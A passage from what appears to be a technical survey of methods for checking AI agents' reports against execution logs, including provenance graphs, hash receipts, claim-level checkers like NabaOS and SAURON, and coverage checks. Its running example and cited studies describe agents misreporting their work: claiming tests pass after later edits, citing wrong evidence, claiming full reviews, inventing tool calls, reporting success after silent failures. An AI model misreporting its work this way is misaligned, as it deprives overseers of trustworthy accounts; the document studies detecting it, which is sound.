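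Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily such citations go wrong. They repeated the planting test of Wallat and colleagues on an open 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited Ledger's biography. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman episode, the model cited the plot summary instead, even though the biography was still among the passages.

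The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. These rates are much lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57% for relevant passages, but the models differ, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every sentence, not only those where the model repeated the planted phrase. They also show that raw rates for passages the model has already cited elsewhere may largely reflect how the experimenter chose the passages, which casts doubt on the earlier figure of 55%. As with the earlier test, these rates don't measure how often ordinary citations are wrong.

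Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points but could have missed a change of two or three.

Logs contain this sort of text even when nobody plants it. An agent that writes "all tests pass" in a plan, a commit message and a progress note creates three log entries that match its eventual claim but aren't evidence for it. A model that matches words could easily cite one of them. Codex's rules limit the agent to citing files and terminal output, which helps, but the agent also writes files. A stricter rule would accept only entries that record a tool's result and exclude any text that originally came from the agent.

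Another limit is that an agent can cite only the material it is given. Transluce's tool Docent investigates large collections of agent runs and produces a report citing the runs behind each claim. It follows a reading plan, a series of steps in which models read logs and pass on their findings. Users can open the plan to trace a claim back to its runs, but each step can cite only the items passed directly into it, not the items that earlier steps cited.

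The same thing happens when a lead agent delegates. If a subagent searches the code and returns "no credentials found", the lead agent can cite that message but not the search, so the reader never learns that the search covered only one of the five folders. Hirsch and colleagues' results suggest this is common in deep research systems. To prevent it, the software has to pass the identifiers of the original log entries along with every summary.

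### Linking afterwards

The alternative is to let the agent write its report and have a separate program, a tracer, look for the evidence. The tracer can search the whole log, including entries the agent might forget or deliberately leave out. It also works with agents that haven't been trained to cite. However, this approach adds a second pass, and the tracer has to infer what the agent meant.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards. It tested four methods of each kind on four sets of questions and claims, almost always with the same 8-billion-parameter model. Two library staff experienced in checking citations judged samples of the output. The cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.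 Fabricated or unlisted sources appeared in 37% and 41% respectively.

On ALCE, one of the four sets, the most advanced method for adding citations after writing cited 75% of the correct sources, compared with 37% for the most advanced method that cites while writing. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, citing while writing was more accurate but found far fewer of the sources. Some of the later-citing methods also check their evidence and search again, so their advantage may come from that extra work rather than the timing. Gao and colleagues' much simpler method, which matches passages to finished sentences, did badly, so a second pass probably helps only if it includes a real search and a check.

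Neither study used execution logs. For logs, it would make sense to use both methods, with the agent citing its evidence and a tracer searching for evidence independently. If they select different entries for a claim, a person has good reason to check that claim.

### How LEDGER builds its links

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents the most detailed design for linking claims to log entries afterwards. LEDGER runs alongside an unmodified agent and turns the agent's log into a graph, a network of nodes connected by labeled edges. A reviewer can start at a conclusion and follow the edges back to the work behind it. Kim and colleagues built their prototype for Codex.

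LEDGER first captures the run through hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points. The prototype's six hooks run at the start of a session, at the user's prompt, before and after a tool call, at a request for permission, and at the end of a turn. Each time a hook runs, it adds a record to a hook log and copies the current transcript. The copy made at the end of a turn becomes the final version. Kim and colleagues treat this transcript as the authoritative record because hooks can miss events.

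A program then sorts the rows of the transcript into trace records, such as messages, tool calls with their results, and parse errors. Each trace record keeps a link to its original row. If a row is missing or has an unfamiliar format, the program notes this instead of silently skipping it. This stage doesn't use a model, and the same transcript should always produce the same records.

Next, a model called the tracer agent groups the trace records into evidence nodes, each representing one unit of work. A command and its output, for example, form a single node because they share an identifier. Other evidence nodes represent artifacts, which are objects left by an action, such as a changed file, a table or a plot. The tracer agent then groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases of the task. Each workflow node belongs to one of six categories: context, plan, inspect,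 execute, validate or claim. The claim category covers final answers and other conclusions addressed to the user.

Six types of edge connect the nodes, and they always run forward in time. The examples below apply them to the web-service task.

| Edge type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The user's request frames the review of 40 files |
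| uses | A step takes an artifact as input | The credential search uses one folder |
| produces | A step creates or changes an artifact | Entry 93 produces a new version of the code |
| informs | A result shapes a later plan or action | The contents of a file inform the bug fix |
| checked_by | A later validation step tests a change | An early edit leads to the test run in entry 88 |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim | Entry 64 supports a production figure of 171 ms |

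Kim and colleagues say the layers deserve different amounts of trust, and they call the graph an audit aid rather than a source of truth. The trace records are copies of what the harness saved, but the tracer agent decided how to group them and which edges to draw, and it can be wrong. The dashboard shows the original records and the tracer's model calls beside the graph, so a reviewer who finds a gap can work out whether the agent or the tracer made the mistake.

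The graph has two further weaknesses for checking reports. A claim node can hold an entire final answer, so a "supports" edge may show that some statement in the answer has evidence without showing which one. LEDGER also has no edge for contradiction. If the tracer detected that entry 64 conflicts with the reported 148 ms, it could only leave out a "supports" edge. Wang and colleagues' list of nine relations includes one for contradiction and another for evidence that is no longer valid.

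Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent had to clean an hourly air-quality dataset and describe the daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script failed because an optional software package was not installed. The graph linked that failure to the repair, the successful second run and the resulting tables and plot. A reviewer could follow the reported pattern back through those artifacts to the source data.

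In the second session, the agent extended NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, with a function that finds a shortest path through given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how existing functions handle missing points, then added a safeguard and a test for it. The final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed that one run had tested the ordered path and another had tested the safeguard. A reviewer could see how much of the function each run had covered.

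These sessions are demonstrations. Kim and colleagues did not plant false claims to see whether the graph exposed them, count wrong edges, or compare reviewers who had the graph with reviewers who had only the log. They also did not rebuild the graph to check whether the tracer would produce the same one, though they suggest this for future work. LEDGER shows that a tracer can produce links a person can follow, but not how often those links are right or how much time they save.

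### When a valid citation and a valid log don't match

Suppose the web-service agent runs on Monday and again on Tuesday, and each log records the test results in entry 88. All 120 tests pass on Monday, but nine fail on Tuesday. If Tuesday's report claims that every test passed and cites entry 88, and the checking software opens Monday's log by mistake, it finds a real entry in a complete log that appears to support the claim. The citation and the log are each valid, but they come from different runs. This mismatch could result from deliberate tampering or from two runs saving their output to the same folder.

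Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a system to detect such mismatches. For each claim, software outside the model produces a receipt, a record that others can use to check the claim. The system relies on hashes, which are short strings of fixed length that a hash function computes from text of any length. With the function they use, SHA-256, changing a single character gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A stored hash therefore acts as a commitment to the text. Anyone who recomputes the hash later will see whether the text has changed, although storing the hash doesn't prevent changes.

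A receipt ties together four things:

- The emission anchor locates the claim in what the agent wrote. It gives the number of the event, the text field, the first and last character positions, and a hash of the claim.
- The source span identifies the evidence by document, position, exact quotation and hash.
- The ordered execution prefix is the sequence of events up to and including the answer, with one hash for the whole sequence. Adding, removing or reordering an event changes this hash.
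- The source version records which version of the document the agent saw and whether it had permission to see it.

The software then combines them into a joint digest, a single hash for the whole set. Slightly simplified, the formula is

D = H(label, E, h, a, R, M).

H is the hash function, and the label marks the result as a receipt so that nobody can substitute a hash made for another purpose. E is the hash of the execution prefix, h the hash of the claim, a the emission anchor, and R the hash of the evidence references. M is the hash of the manifest, which identifies the run, the documents and their versions. To check a receipt, a program extracts the claim from the stored answer, rereads the evidence, recomputes all the hashes and compares the results. The hashes will differ if, for example, somebody has moved Monday's evidence into Tuesday's receipt.

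The anchor works only if the claim appears word for word in the agent's output. This conflicts with the advice to rewrite claims so that they stand alone, because a rewritten claim such as "all tests pass on the delivered version" may appear nowhere in the report. A system that does both would have to store the original words for the anchor and the rewritten claim for the judge.

### How well the receipts catch substitutions

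Hu and colleagues took valid receipts and changed one association at a time, for instance by replacing the claim, the evidence, the run or the document version. They ran 128 trials for each of ten types of substitution. The check caught 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. They also compared the check with simpler records, and the table shows the detection rate for four types of substitution.

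| Stored record | Claim | Evidence | Run | Source version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 0.1094 | 0.7109 | 0.0234 | 0.6406 |
| Log only | 0.0312 | 0.0156 | 0.5781 | 0.0859 |
| Citation and separate log | 0.1797 | 0.7344 | 0.6328 | 0.6875 |
| The same with a shared run ID | 0.2266 | 0.7578 | 0.9453 | 0.7109 |
| Joint contract | 0.9922 | 1.0000 | 0.9922 | 1.0000 |

The joint contract detected 99.22% of transplanted claims, compared with 17.97% for a citation stored beside a separate log. A shared run ID prevents most mix-ups between Monday's and Tuesday's runs, but it does little to detect transplanted claims because it doesn't tie the evidence to a particular sentence. The overhead is small, with a receipt taking up about 1.9 kilobytes and the online check taking about half a millisecond.

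The high scores mainly confirm that the software implements the design correctly, since a hash is supposed to expose any change to the text it covers. When Hu and colleagues removed one part of the check at a time, detection of the corresponding substitution fell to between 0.0156 and 0.0625, as one would expect. Their main demonstration of the receipts was also very simple. It used 128 records from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and took the title of the top-ranked document as the claim, so the claim always appeared word for word in the evidence.

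Ordinary agent errors also happen at a different point. The web-service agent made its mistake when it chose entry 61 for the production response time, and no one swapped anything afterwards. The software would issue a valid receipt for that false claim, with the right quotation from the right log. Hu and colleagues deliberately separate the question of whether a receipt is valid from whether the evidence supports the claim. In their tests of support, a valid receipt alone would have let through 94% of unsupported pairs. Receipts are most useful when reports and logs pass between systems or organizations, where files can get mixed up and someone may have a motive to alter them.

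### Evidence that is out of date

The second claim in the web-service report, "all tests pass", shows why a link needs to identify the version tested. Entry 88 is real, belongs to the right run and records 120 passes, but the edit at entry 93 came later. A receipt that covers only the entry's text and the order of events will still verify. That order is enough to reveal the problem, but a hash only confirms the order. A separate check still has to compare the version the agent tested with the version it delivered.

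To detect code changes made after a test run, the harness can store a hash of the code with every run and compare it with a hash of the final code. Hu and colleagues tested the equivalent check on documents, replacing some with newer versions, and the strictest policy rejected 189 of 190 outdated citations. They did not test it on code, but the comparison would work in the same way. LEDGER's graph offers a less exact version of this check. Its edges run forward in time, so an edit made after the last test run has no outgoing "checked_by" edge, and a program could search for such edits.

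The comparison is strict, so any change to the code makes an earlier result look stale, even a corrected spelling mistake in a comment. Wang and colleagues note that deciding whether evidence is still valid requires knowing about timing and authority, as well as the content of the two records. OpenAI avoided this judgment by instructing Codex to run every check a project lists for it after its last change, even if it changed only the documentation. This is the better solution for short test suites, because the evidence is then current. If the tests take hours, the report can instead mention that the agent edited the code after they passed.

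### Trusting the recorder

Hashes protect the entries in a log but can't show that the recorder captured everything. Hu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a trustworthy harness and logger. The software computes the execution hash only after the answer, so the hash can't reveal whether somebody altered or left out an entry before then.

Logs can have gaps even when nobody interferes with them. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex hooks intercept only simple shell commands and miss web searches and some other tools. A log built from those hooks alone could lack an entry for an action that the agent did take. If the agent reports messaging the on-call engineer and such a log has no entry for the message, the missing entry does not show that the agent invented it.

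The recorder also can't verify that a tool's output is true. If a test script prints "120 passed" without running anything, the log will contain that line, and the receipt will confirm that the line is unchanged. Coding agents often write or edit test scripts themselves, so a checker may need to examine the script as well as its output.

Finally, whoever holds the log might change it. Wang and colleagues distinguish logs that software simply writes, logs that reveal later changes, and attested logs, which have even stronger protection. They found neither of the last two in the descriptions of observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Hu and colleagues suggest signed logs that accept only additions, or hardware that certifies the source of each record. NabaOS, an existing system, signs its receipts. Without such protection, a customer who receives a report and a log from the company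 that ran the agent has to trust that company for both.

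## Checking that the cited entry supports the claim

A cited entry can be real, unaltered, and from the right run without supporting the claim. Entry 12, which the web-service agent cites for the claim about credentials, is an example. A checker therefore has to test support separately, after confirming those three things.

There are two ways to check whether a cited log entry supports a claim. A mechanical check compares fields, numbers or words by a fixed rule, so it is fast and always gives the same result for the same input. A model check uses a language model to judge whether the entry supports the claim, as most recent studies of citations do. Models can handle paraphrase and detect a missing qualifier, but their mistakes are hard to predict, and text in the log can mislead them.

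### A rule for each kind of claim

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a mechanical checker for personal assistants that handle email, calendars and similar tasks. The harness creates a receipt for every tool call, listing an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and the raw output. The receipt also includes a few facts that a program extracts from the output, such as senders' names or prices. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID but never the key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

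Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count or the extracted facts, which the checker compares with the claims, without invalidating the signature. Adding those fields to the formula would fix this.

NabaOS chooses which rule to apply to a claim based on the kind of evidence the claim depends on. A prompt attached to every model call tells the model to tag each factual claim in its response with one of six categories and the ID of a receipt. The categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge.

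| Category | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | Alice sent three emails | The receipt exists, its signature is valid, and its count and facts match the claim |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | The premises appear in the receipt's facts |
| Comparison | This bill is higher than the last one | The comparison is valid |
| External source | Reuters expects interest rates to rise | The agent fetched a page from that source |
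| Absence | No emails match the search | The cited call returned zero results |
| Ungrounded | An opinion with no tool evidence | None; NabaOS flags the claim |

Basu does not explain how the software tests whether a comparison is valid. The other rules are simple enough to try on the fifth claim in the web-service report, that the on-call engineer was notified.

If the agent tags this claim as direct tool output, it has to name a receipt. If it invents an ID, the lookup fails and NabaOS reports an invented tool call. If it uses a real ID from another call, such as the test run in entry 88, the comparison should fail because that receipt's facts contain test counts and no message. If it provides no tag or admits that it has no evidence, the claim counts as ungrounded. The claim is most likely to pass if the agent tags it as "inference", because NabaOS then checks only that the premises exist,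 not that the conclusion follows from them. Even then, the reader would see that the agent had only inferred that somebody notified the engineer.

NabaOS would probably pass three of the other claims, though. The credential search returned zero results, so the absence rule accepts the claim about credentials. The receipt for entry 88 shows 120 passing tests, which matches "all tests pass". The receipt for entry 61 contains the value 148, but a matching number doesn't show that the value came from the right run. The receipt would expose the error only if the extracted facts included the server's name.

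Other rules that look only for a tool call have a similar weakness. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector for agents that extract values from datasheets. To test it, the researchers withheld some of the agents' tools and fixed the final values to look sound. The detector caught every completed run of this kind on all three models. However, its rules check only whether the agent used its tools, so an agent that used them on the wrong document would pass.

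### How many errors NabaOS catches

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 had no inserted errors. Basu made the other 1,200 by inserting one of six types of error into correct responses, with 200 responses for each type.

| Inserted error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
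| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Invented source | 78.4% |

The false alarm rate on the clean responses was 4%. A simpler method, which measured how similar each claim was in meaning to the tool's output, detected 52% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 18%.

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%. The six types are equally frequent, so the overall rate should equal the average of their six rates, which is about 87%. Basu doesn't explain the difference. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 200 (94.2% would be 188.4). They may be averages over repeated runs, but Basu doesn't mention any.

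NabaOS also missed about one invented tool call in 17, which is odd because looking up an ID should be an exact test. Sources are harder to check because the software may have to fetch a web page again, and the page may have changed or be unavailable. Checking inferences depends on the model tagging them correctly. If it tags every inference as direct tool output, the checker can only roughly compare the claim with the receipt's facts.

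About 92% of responses from Claude models followed the tagging instructions, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models. NabaOS cautiously treats an untagged response as entirely ungrounded, so 8% to 15% of responses would come with a warning regardless of accuracy. The share of sound responses that get a warning in practice is therefore probably higher than 4%.

The inserted errors are also more clear-cut than the ones agents make on their own. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" contradicts one field of one receipt, but an agent that updates one form and reports that all the changes are in place creates no such conflict. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and distributed differently, so these rates show only how well the rules work on errors that fit them.

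A harness can prevent some invented tool calls without a checker. In the tests described in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), most invented calls arose because the harness accepted a requested action and a final answer in the same output. The model wrote the request and then answered as if it had the result, without waiting for it. To prevent this, a harness can stop the model after each request or reject any final answer that follows an action the harness has not yet performed.

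### Matching names, numbers and words

A checker can also compare the report's text directly with the log's, without tags or receipts. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested a rule requiring every identifier, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear somewhere in a tool's output. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, and 20.9% of their answers passed. A model judge that read the question, the full log and the answer accepted only 6.4%.

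Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary for support but not sufficient. Their figures support only the claim that it is not sufficient. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of answers, which implies that about 2.5% of answers passed both. The judge therefore accepted more answers that failed the rule than answers that passed it. An exact match may reject a supported answer because, for example, the answer writes a path differently from the tool. The judge may also have been wrong, and no human labels are available to check its verdicts.

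Elkoussy and Perez point out another gap in the rule. An answer with no names or numbers passes automatically because there is nothing to look for. When they told the larger models to answer only from evidence, most of the improvement came from refusals. An agent's report consisting only of "everything went smoothly" would also pass.

Hu and colleagues tested a looser rule, word overlap. Let T(c) be the set of different words in the claim and T(s) the set in the evidence, leaving out one-letter words. The rule accepts the evidence if it contains the whole claim word for word, or if

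|T(c) ∩ T(s)| / |T(c)| ≥ 0.5,

which means that at least half of the claim's words also occur in the evidence. Consider "The production response time is 148 ms" and the staging benchmark in entry 61. The claim has seven words. The description of entry 61 contains five of them (all except "production" and "is"), so the overlap is 71% and the rule accepts the claim. The one word that makes the claim false counts no more than any other.

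Hu and colleagues found that the rule often accepts unsupported claims. In a set of 20 hand-picked cases, it accepted eight of the 11 unsupported claims, a false acceptance rate of 73%. It also accepted all 16 claims they wrote to share words with the evidence without being supported by it.

They then added four conditions. Every number, name and time expression in the claim must also occur in the evidence, and the two texts must not contain opposite terms from a fixed list of 23 pairs, such as "before" and "after". They compared this stricter rule, which they call a conflict-aware guard, with other methods on 384 new claim-evidence pairs. Two people labeled these pairs independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

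| Method | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 32.3% | 88.5% | 0.80 |
| Conflict-aware guard | 7.3% | 85.4% | 0.89 |
| Entailment model | 14.6% | 87.0% | 0.86 |
| Language model as judge | 12.0% | 88.5% | 0.88 |

The guard accepted the fewest unsupported claims and took 0.23 milliseconds per pair, compared with 0.73 seconds for the language model. Each of the four conditions helped. The condition on numbers reduced false acceptance from 32.3% to 24.5% by itself, and adding the one on names reduced it to 16.7%. On types of wording that Hu and colleagues had held out when developing the guard, false acceptance rose to 9.4%, and the guard and the language model had nearly the same F1.

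These results come from ordinary prose, and the guard would need a different list for execution logs. Many of its 23 pairs are colors, and others are verbs such as "arrived" and "left". None contrasts production with staging, so the guard would still accept the 148 ms claim unless its software treated "production" as a name. Someone adapting it could add pairs such as "passed" and "skipped" or "dry run" and "deployed", but would have to think of each pair in advance.

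### How SAURON uses a model

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that combines exact comparisons with model checks. SAURON grades an agent's finished work against a rubric, a list of criteria the work has to meet, instead of checking a report claim by claim. But its way of testing each piece of evidence would work just as well for reports.

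SAURON has access to the execution log and to the final state, meaning the files and stored data that exist when the agent stops. A model called the investigator searches both with queries that return a limited amount of text. When it finds something relevant, it submits an evidence atom,

a = (x, t, ℓ),

where x is a claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is a locator, such as the identifier of a log entry or the path to a stored value. There are twelve types, including the absence of a tool call, the order of two events and a disagreement between the log and the final state.

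In one episode, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The investigator found that the saved report listed $1,147 for Amazon, while the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The investigator submitted each figure as an atom with its own locator.

A separate component, the evidence verifier, fetches the content at the locator and rejects the atom if it can't retrieve anything. It then chooses a check based on the type of evidence. Software makes the exact comparisons, such as whether a stored value equals the claimed one or whether one event came before another. Passing such a comparison verifies the atom only if the claim states exactly what the software tested.

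All other claims go to the faithfulness checker, a model call that includes only the claim and the cited content, leaving out the investigator's reasoning because it might influence the result. The checker's prompt allows minor paraphrase but rules out added facts, "causal leaps", and words such as "always" and "never" when the source can't establish them. If the checker rejects a claim, the investigator gets the reason and can try again.

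Finally, the investigator proposes a verdict on the criterion, and a component called the verdict finalizer decides whether to accept it. The proposal must cite at least one verified atom, and the cited atoms must be relevant and sufficient. In the house-fund episode, the two verified Amazon totals differ, which justifies the verdict that the agent did not meet the criterion. If the investigator runs out of budget first, the criterion counts as unmet and is marked as missing evidence.

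Applied to the web-service log, the checks should work out as follows.

| Proposed claim | Evidence | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the messaging tool | All recorded tool calls | Exact | Verified |
| The edit came after the test run | Entries 88 and 93 | Exact | Verified |
| There are no hard-coded credentials | Entry 12 | Model | Rejected: one folder out of five |
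| The production response time is 148 ms | Entry 61 | Model | Rejected: staging server |

The first atom is strong but not conclusive evidence against the claim that the engineer was notified. According to SAURON's instructions, a missing tool call proves only that the agent did not use that particular tool. The agent might have sent a message by running a shell command, so the investigator would have to check the shell commands too.

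### How accurate SAURON is

The main test used 100 episodes in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant. People had graded 2,586 criteria for these episodes, and about 30% were unmet. SAURON had to find the unmet ones, so precision here is the share of its "unmet" verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that it found.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON had an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, the strongest of the four rival systems, scored 0.92 and cost more to run. By default, Gandalf inspects the final state but not the log, and it fell further behind SAURON on criteria about the agent's actions (0.90 against 0.97). Autorubric, a judge that reads only the agent's final response, much like a supervisor who reads only the report, scored 0.65.

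Sanayei and colleagues also built 637 pairs of episodes, each with one version that contained a planted fault and one that did not. The faults included tool calls deleted from the log and claims about actions the agent had never taken. SAURON caught 97% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 2%. Given the full log, Gandalf caught 74% with a false alarm rate of 7%. Autorubric caught 84% with a false alarm rate of 13%.

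To find out which parts of the design mattered, Sanayei and colleagues removed them one at a time on a smaller set of 860 verdicts. Without access to the log, F1 fell by 0.15. Without any verification of the investigator's claims, F1 fell by only 0.03, and the cost fell by 40%. Removing the faithfulness checker alone also lowered F1 by 0.03, so the whole benefit of verification came from this model-based check. Sending the exact comparisons to the model as well made no measurable difference to accuracy or cost.

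Being able to search the log therefore matters much more than having a second model check the first one's findings, at least when the first is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact comparisons contributed little, partly because few claims in this set needed them. They may still be worth keeping because an agent cannot get past them with persuasive text. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent writes into its log or files can mislead the model-based checks, and they did not test SAURON against agents trained to exploit it.

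All these episodes also come from one agent model and one kind of work. On TRAIL, a benchmark of real agent errors, SAURON's scores were much lower.

SAURON and the human graders disagreed on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of the disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. SAURON usually applied the criteria more strictly. For example, one criterion required a section of the agent's output to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026, and SAURON marked it unmet because the text left out the year. In another case it was more lenient, accepting debt payments of $1,470 and $570 where the criterion asked for a total of $2,040.

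Agents' reports will cause the same kind of dispute. Whether a log supports "all tests pass" may depend on whether skipped tests count. A better model can't settle that by reading the log more carefully, so someone has to define the phrase, preferably before the agent starts work.

### When the log and the final state disagree

A log entry records what a tool returned, which may differ from what the tool did. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that a successful tool call does not show that the agent completed the task correctly.

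In *Experience Rot*, for example, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar service in which an agent had to schedule an event with two participants. The agent had done a similar task before, when the field for participants was called "attendees". The service had since renamed the field "guests", and the tool's current description listed the new name, but the agent used the old one. The service ignored the unknown field, replied that it had accepted the request, and stored an event with no participants. The agent then told the user that the event was scheduled.

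A checker that compared this report with the log would find a request containing both names, followed by a reply indicating success, even though nobody was invited. Read strictly, the entry supports only the claim that the service accepted the request, but a model or a person could easily take it as proof that both people were invited.

Xu and colleagues ran such tests with six models and several kinds of change, including renamed fields and numbers with reversed meanings. When the documentation was complete, 348 runs failed after a change, and the agent reported success in 347 of them. The researchers designed the changes to be silent, so this does not show how often the problem occurs in practice, but the agents produced the false reports on their own. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which four of five production interfaces ignored an undeclared field without returning an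 error.

SAURON can catch such cases because it compares the log with the final state. Sanayei and colleagues planted two faults of this type. In one, they changed a stored value so it no longer matched the value the agent had reported. In the other, they removed a value that a tool had reported as saved. The scores below are detection rates minus false alarm rates, so 1 is perfect.

| System | Changed value | Missing value |
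|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf with full log | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric with full log | −0.94 | −0.20 |

Archipelago, which compares snapshots of the state from before and after the run, did well on this fault but badly on most others. Autorubric's very low scores may be misleading. It could not inspect the final state, so it may often have declined to judge, and the scoring treats each refusal as both a missed fault and a false alarm. Gandalf's scores are more informative because it failed even with access to both the log and the state, which a system can have without ever comparing them.

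Many checkers will have only the log, since the final state may be on a customer's server or may have changed by the time anyone looks. The agent can create the missing evidence during the run by reading back what it has just written. In the calendar example, fetching the stored event would have added a log entry with an empty list of participants. Xu and colleagues found that checking results after writing worked but more than doubled the number of model calls. A checker could limit the extra calls by requiring a read-back entry only for claims that matter, such as a completed payment or a deployed fix.

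### Claims that no log entry can settle

Reports also contain statements that no log entry could establish. For example, the web-service agent might write that it chose a small fix because it was safer than a larger one, that the code is now easier to maintain, or that a slow database caused the delays.

The first statement gives a reason for the agent's choice of fix. The log shows which fix the agent made and may include its explanation, but that explanation is only another statement by the agent. Hu and colleagues cite audits showing that models' explanations can differ from the actions they accompany. If the log shows the agent trying or describing both fixes, a checker can confirm that it considered them, but should leave the reason unverified.

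The claim about maintenance is a judgment of quality, but parts of it may be measurable, such as the number of duplicated lines before and after the edit. If the agent reports those measurements, a checker can test them, and the reader can decide whether the code is easier to maintain.

The claim about the database is causal, and a sequence of events cannot establish causation. If the agent only saw slow responses and then found a slow database query, SAURON's faithfulness checker should reject the explanation as a causal leap. NabaOS would accept it as an inference because its premises exist, and would label it that way for the reader. The agent could strengthen its case by measuring the response time with the query removed and again with it restored. A checker could verify both measurements, but deciding whether they rule out every other cause would still take judgment.

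NabaOS's approach seems better suited to reports, because readers often want the agent's explanation even if it is uncertain. Basu gives the example of a medical assistant that reports a blood pressure of 120/80 and adds that this suggests low cardiovascular risk. Deleting the second statement would remove something useful, but marking both as verified would mislead the patient. In Basu's tests, 71.2% of the claims in the ungrounded category were correct, so a checker that treated every such claim as false would be wrong about most of them, though it isn't clear how Basu scored opinions.

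## Checking claims of complete work and finding omissions

The web-service agent claims to have reviewed all 40 files. It could cite a real, relevant log entry that shows it opening one of them, but that wouldn't prove the claim, which is false if the agent skipped even one file. A skipped file leaves no entry to cite. The claim that the code contains no credentials has the same problem. To check either claim, software has to identify everything the claim covers and look for anything missing from the log.

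### Computing the gap

Let S be the scope of a claim, meaning all the items it covers, and let X be the items that the log shows the agent examined. The gap is the set difference

S ∖ X,

which contains every item in S that is not in X. Coverage is |S ∩ X| / |S|, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in S.

| Claim | S | X | S ∖ X | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 files were reviewed | 40 files | 31 files | 9 files | 77.5% |
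| There are no hard-coded credentials | 5 folders | 1 folder | 4 folders | 20% |

If the log is complete, the agent left nine files unopened, which contradicts its claim of a full review. It also left four folders unsearched, so its claim about credentials is unsupported but could still be true.

The list of files the agent was supposed to review has to come from somewhere other than the agent's report. If the agent supplies the list, it can review 31 of 40 files, leave out the nine it skipped, and score 31 out of 31. A list the harness makes before the run is safer, and it also preserves the names of files the agent later deletes. Somebody still has to decide whether "all files" includes generated code or copies of third-party libraries.

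An agent can read a file without opening it by name, for example by printing a whole folder with one shell command or by delegating the work to a subagent. A checker that counts only calls to the file-reading tool would wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't read the file. A command can also name a file without displaying any of its contents.

### When a search finds nothing

A claim that something is absent needs full coverage and a search that could find the thing in question. If the web-service agent had searched all five folders for the word "password", it would have had full coverage but still missed a key stored under the name "token". NabaOS's rule for absence claims tests neither condition, because it checks only whether the cited call returned zero results.

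*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) gives an example of a search that is too weak. It tests agents on finding every matching document in collections of thousands, and in one task the documents were programming contest submissions and the agent had to find all the faulty ones. GPT-6.1-Sol, working in Codex, ran the programs on each problem's sample inputs. Of the 305 faulty programs, 221 passed all the sample tests and failed only on hidden ones, and the agent missed 197 of those 221 programs.

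Agents also stop searching too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in online stores that steer them towards worse products. Agents often stated that they had searched enough, whether or not they had. In a version where the best product was deep in the results, one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time buying a product from the first of 88 pages.

A narrower claim is much easier to support. Entry 12 shows that a particular search of one folder found no match. If an agent reports the folder and the search pattern, one citation can support the claim, and the reader can see what remains to be searched.

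### Reconciling in both directions

Reconciliation applies the same set operation to the whole report and the whole log. Let C be the claims in the report and A the claims that the log supports. Let M be the events that a reader needs to know about and N the events that the report mentions. The checker computes two differences:

- C ∖ A, the claims without evidence
- M ∖ N, the events that matter but have no mention

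For the web-service report, C ∖ A contains all five claims. The agent could empty this set by deleting the claims or by correcting them, for instance by writing that it reviewed 31 of the 40 files and that the tests passed before its last edit. Either way, the reader would still not learn about the cache directory. If M includes deletions, M ∖ N contains entry 97 until the agent mentions it.

The software can extract C from the report, but M isn't written down anywhere. Someone has to decide which events matter.

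### Which events need a mention

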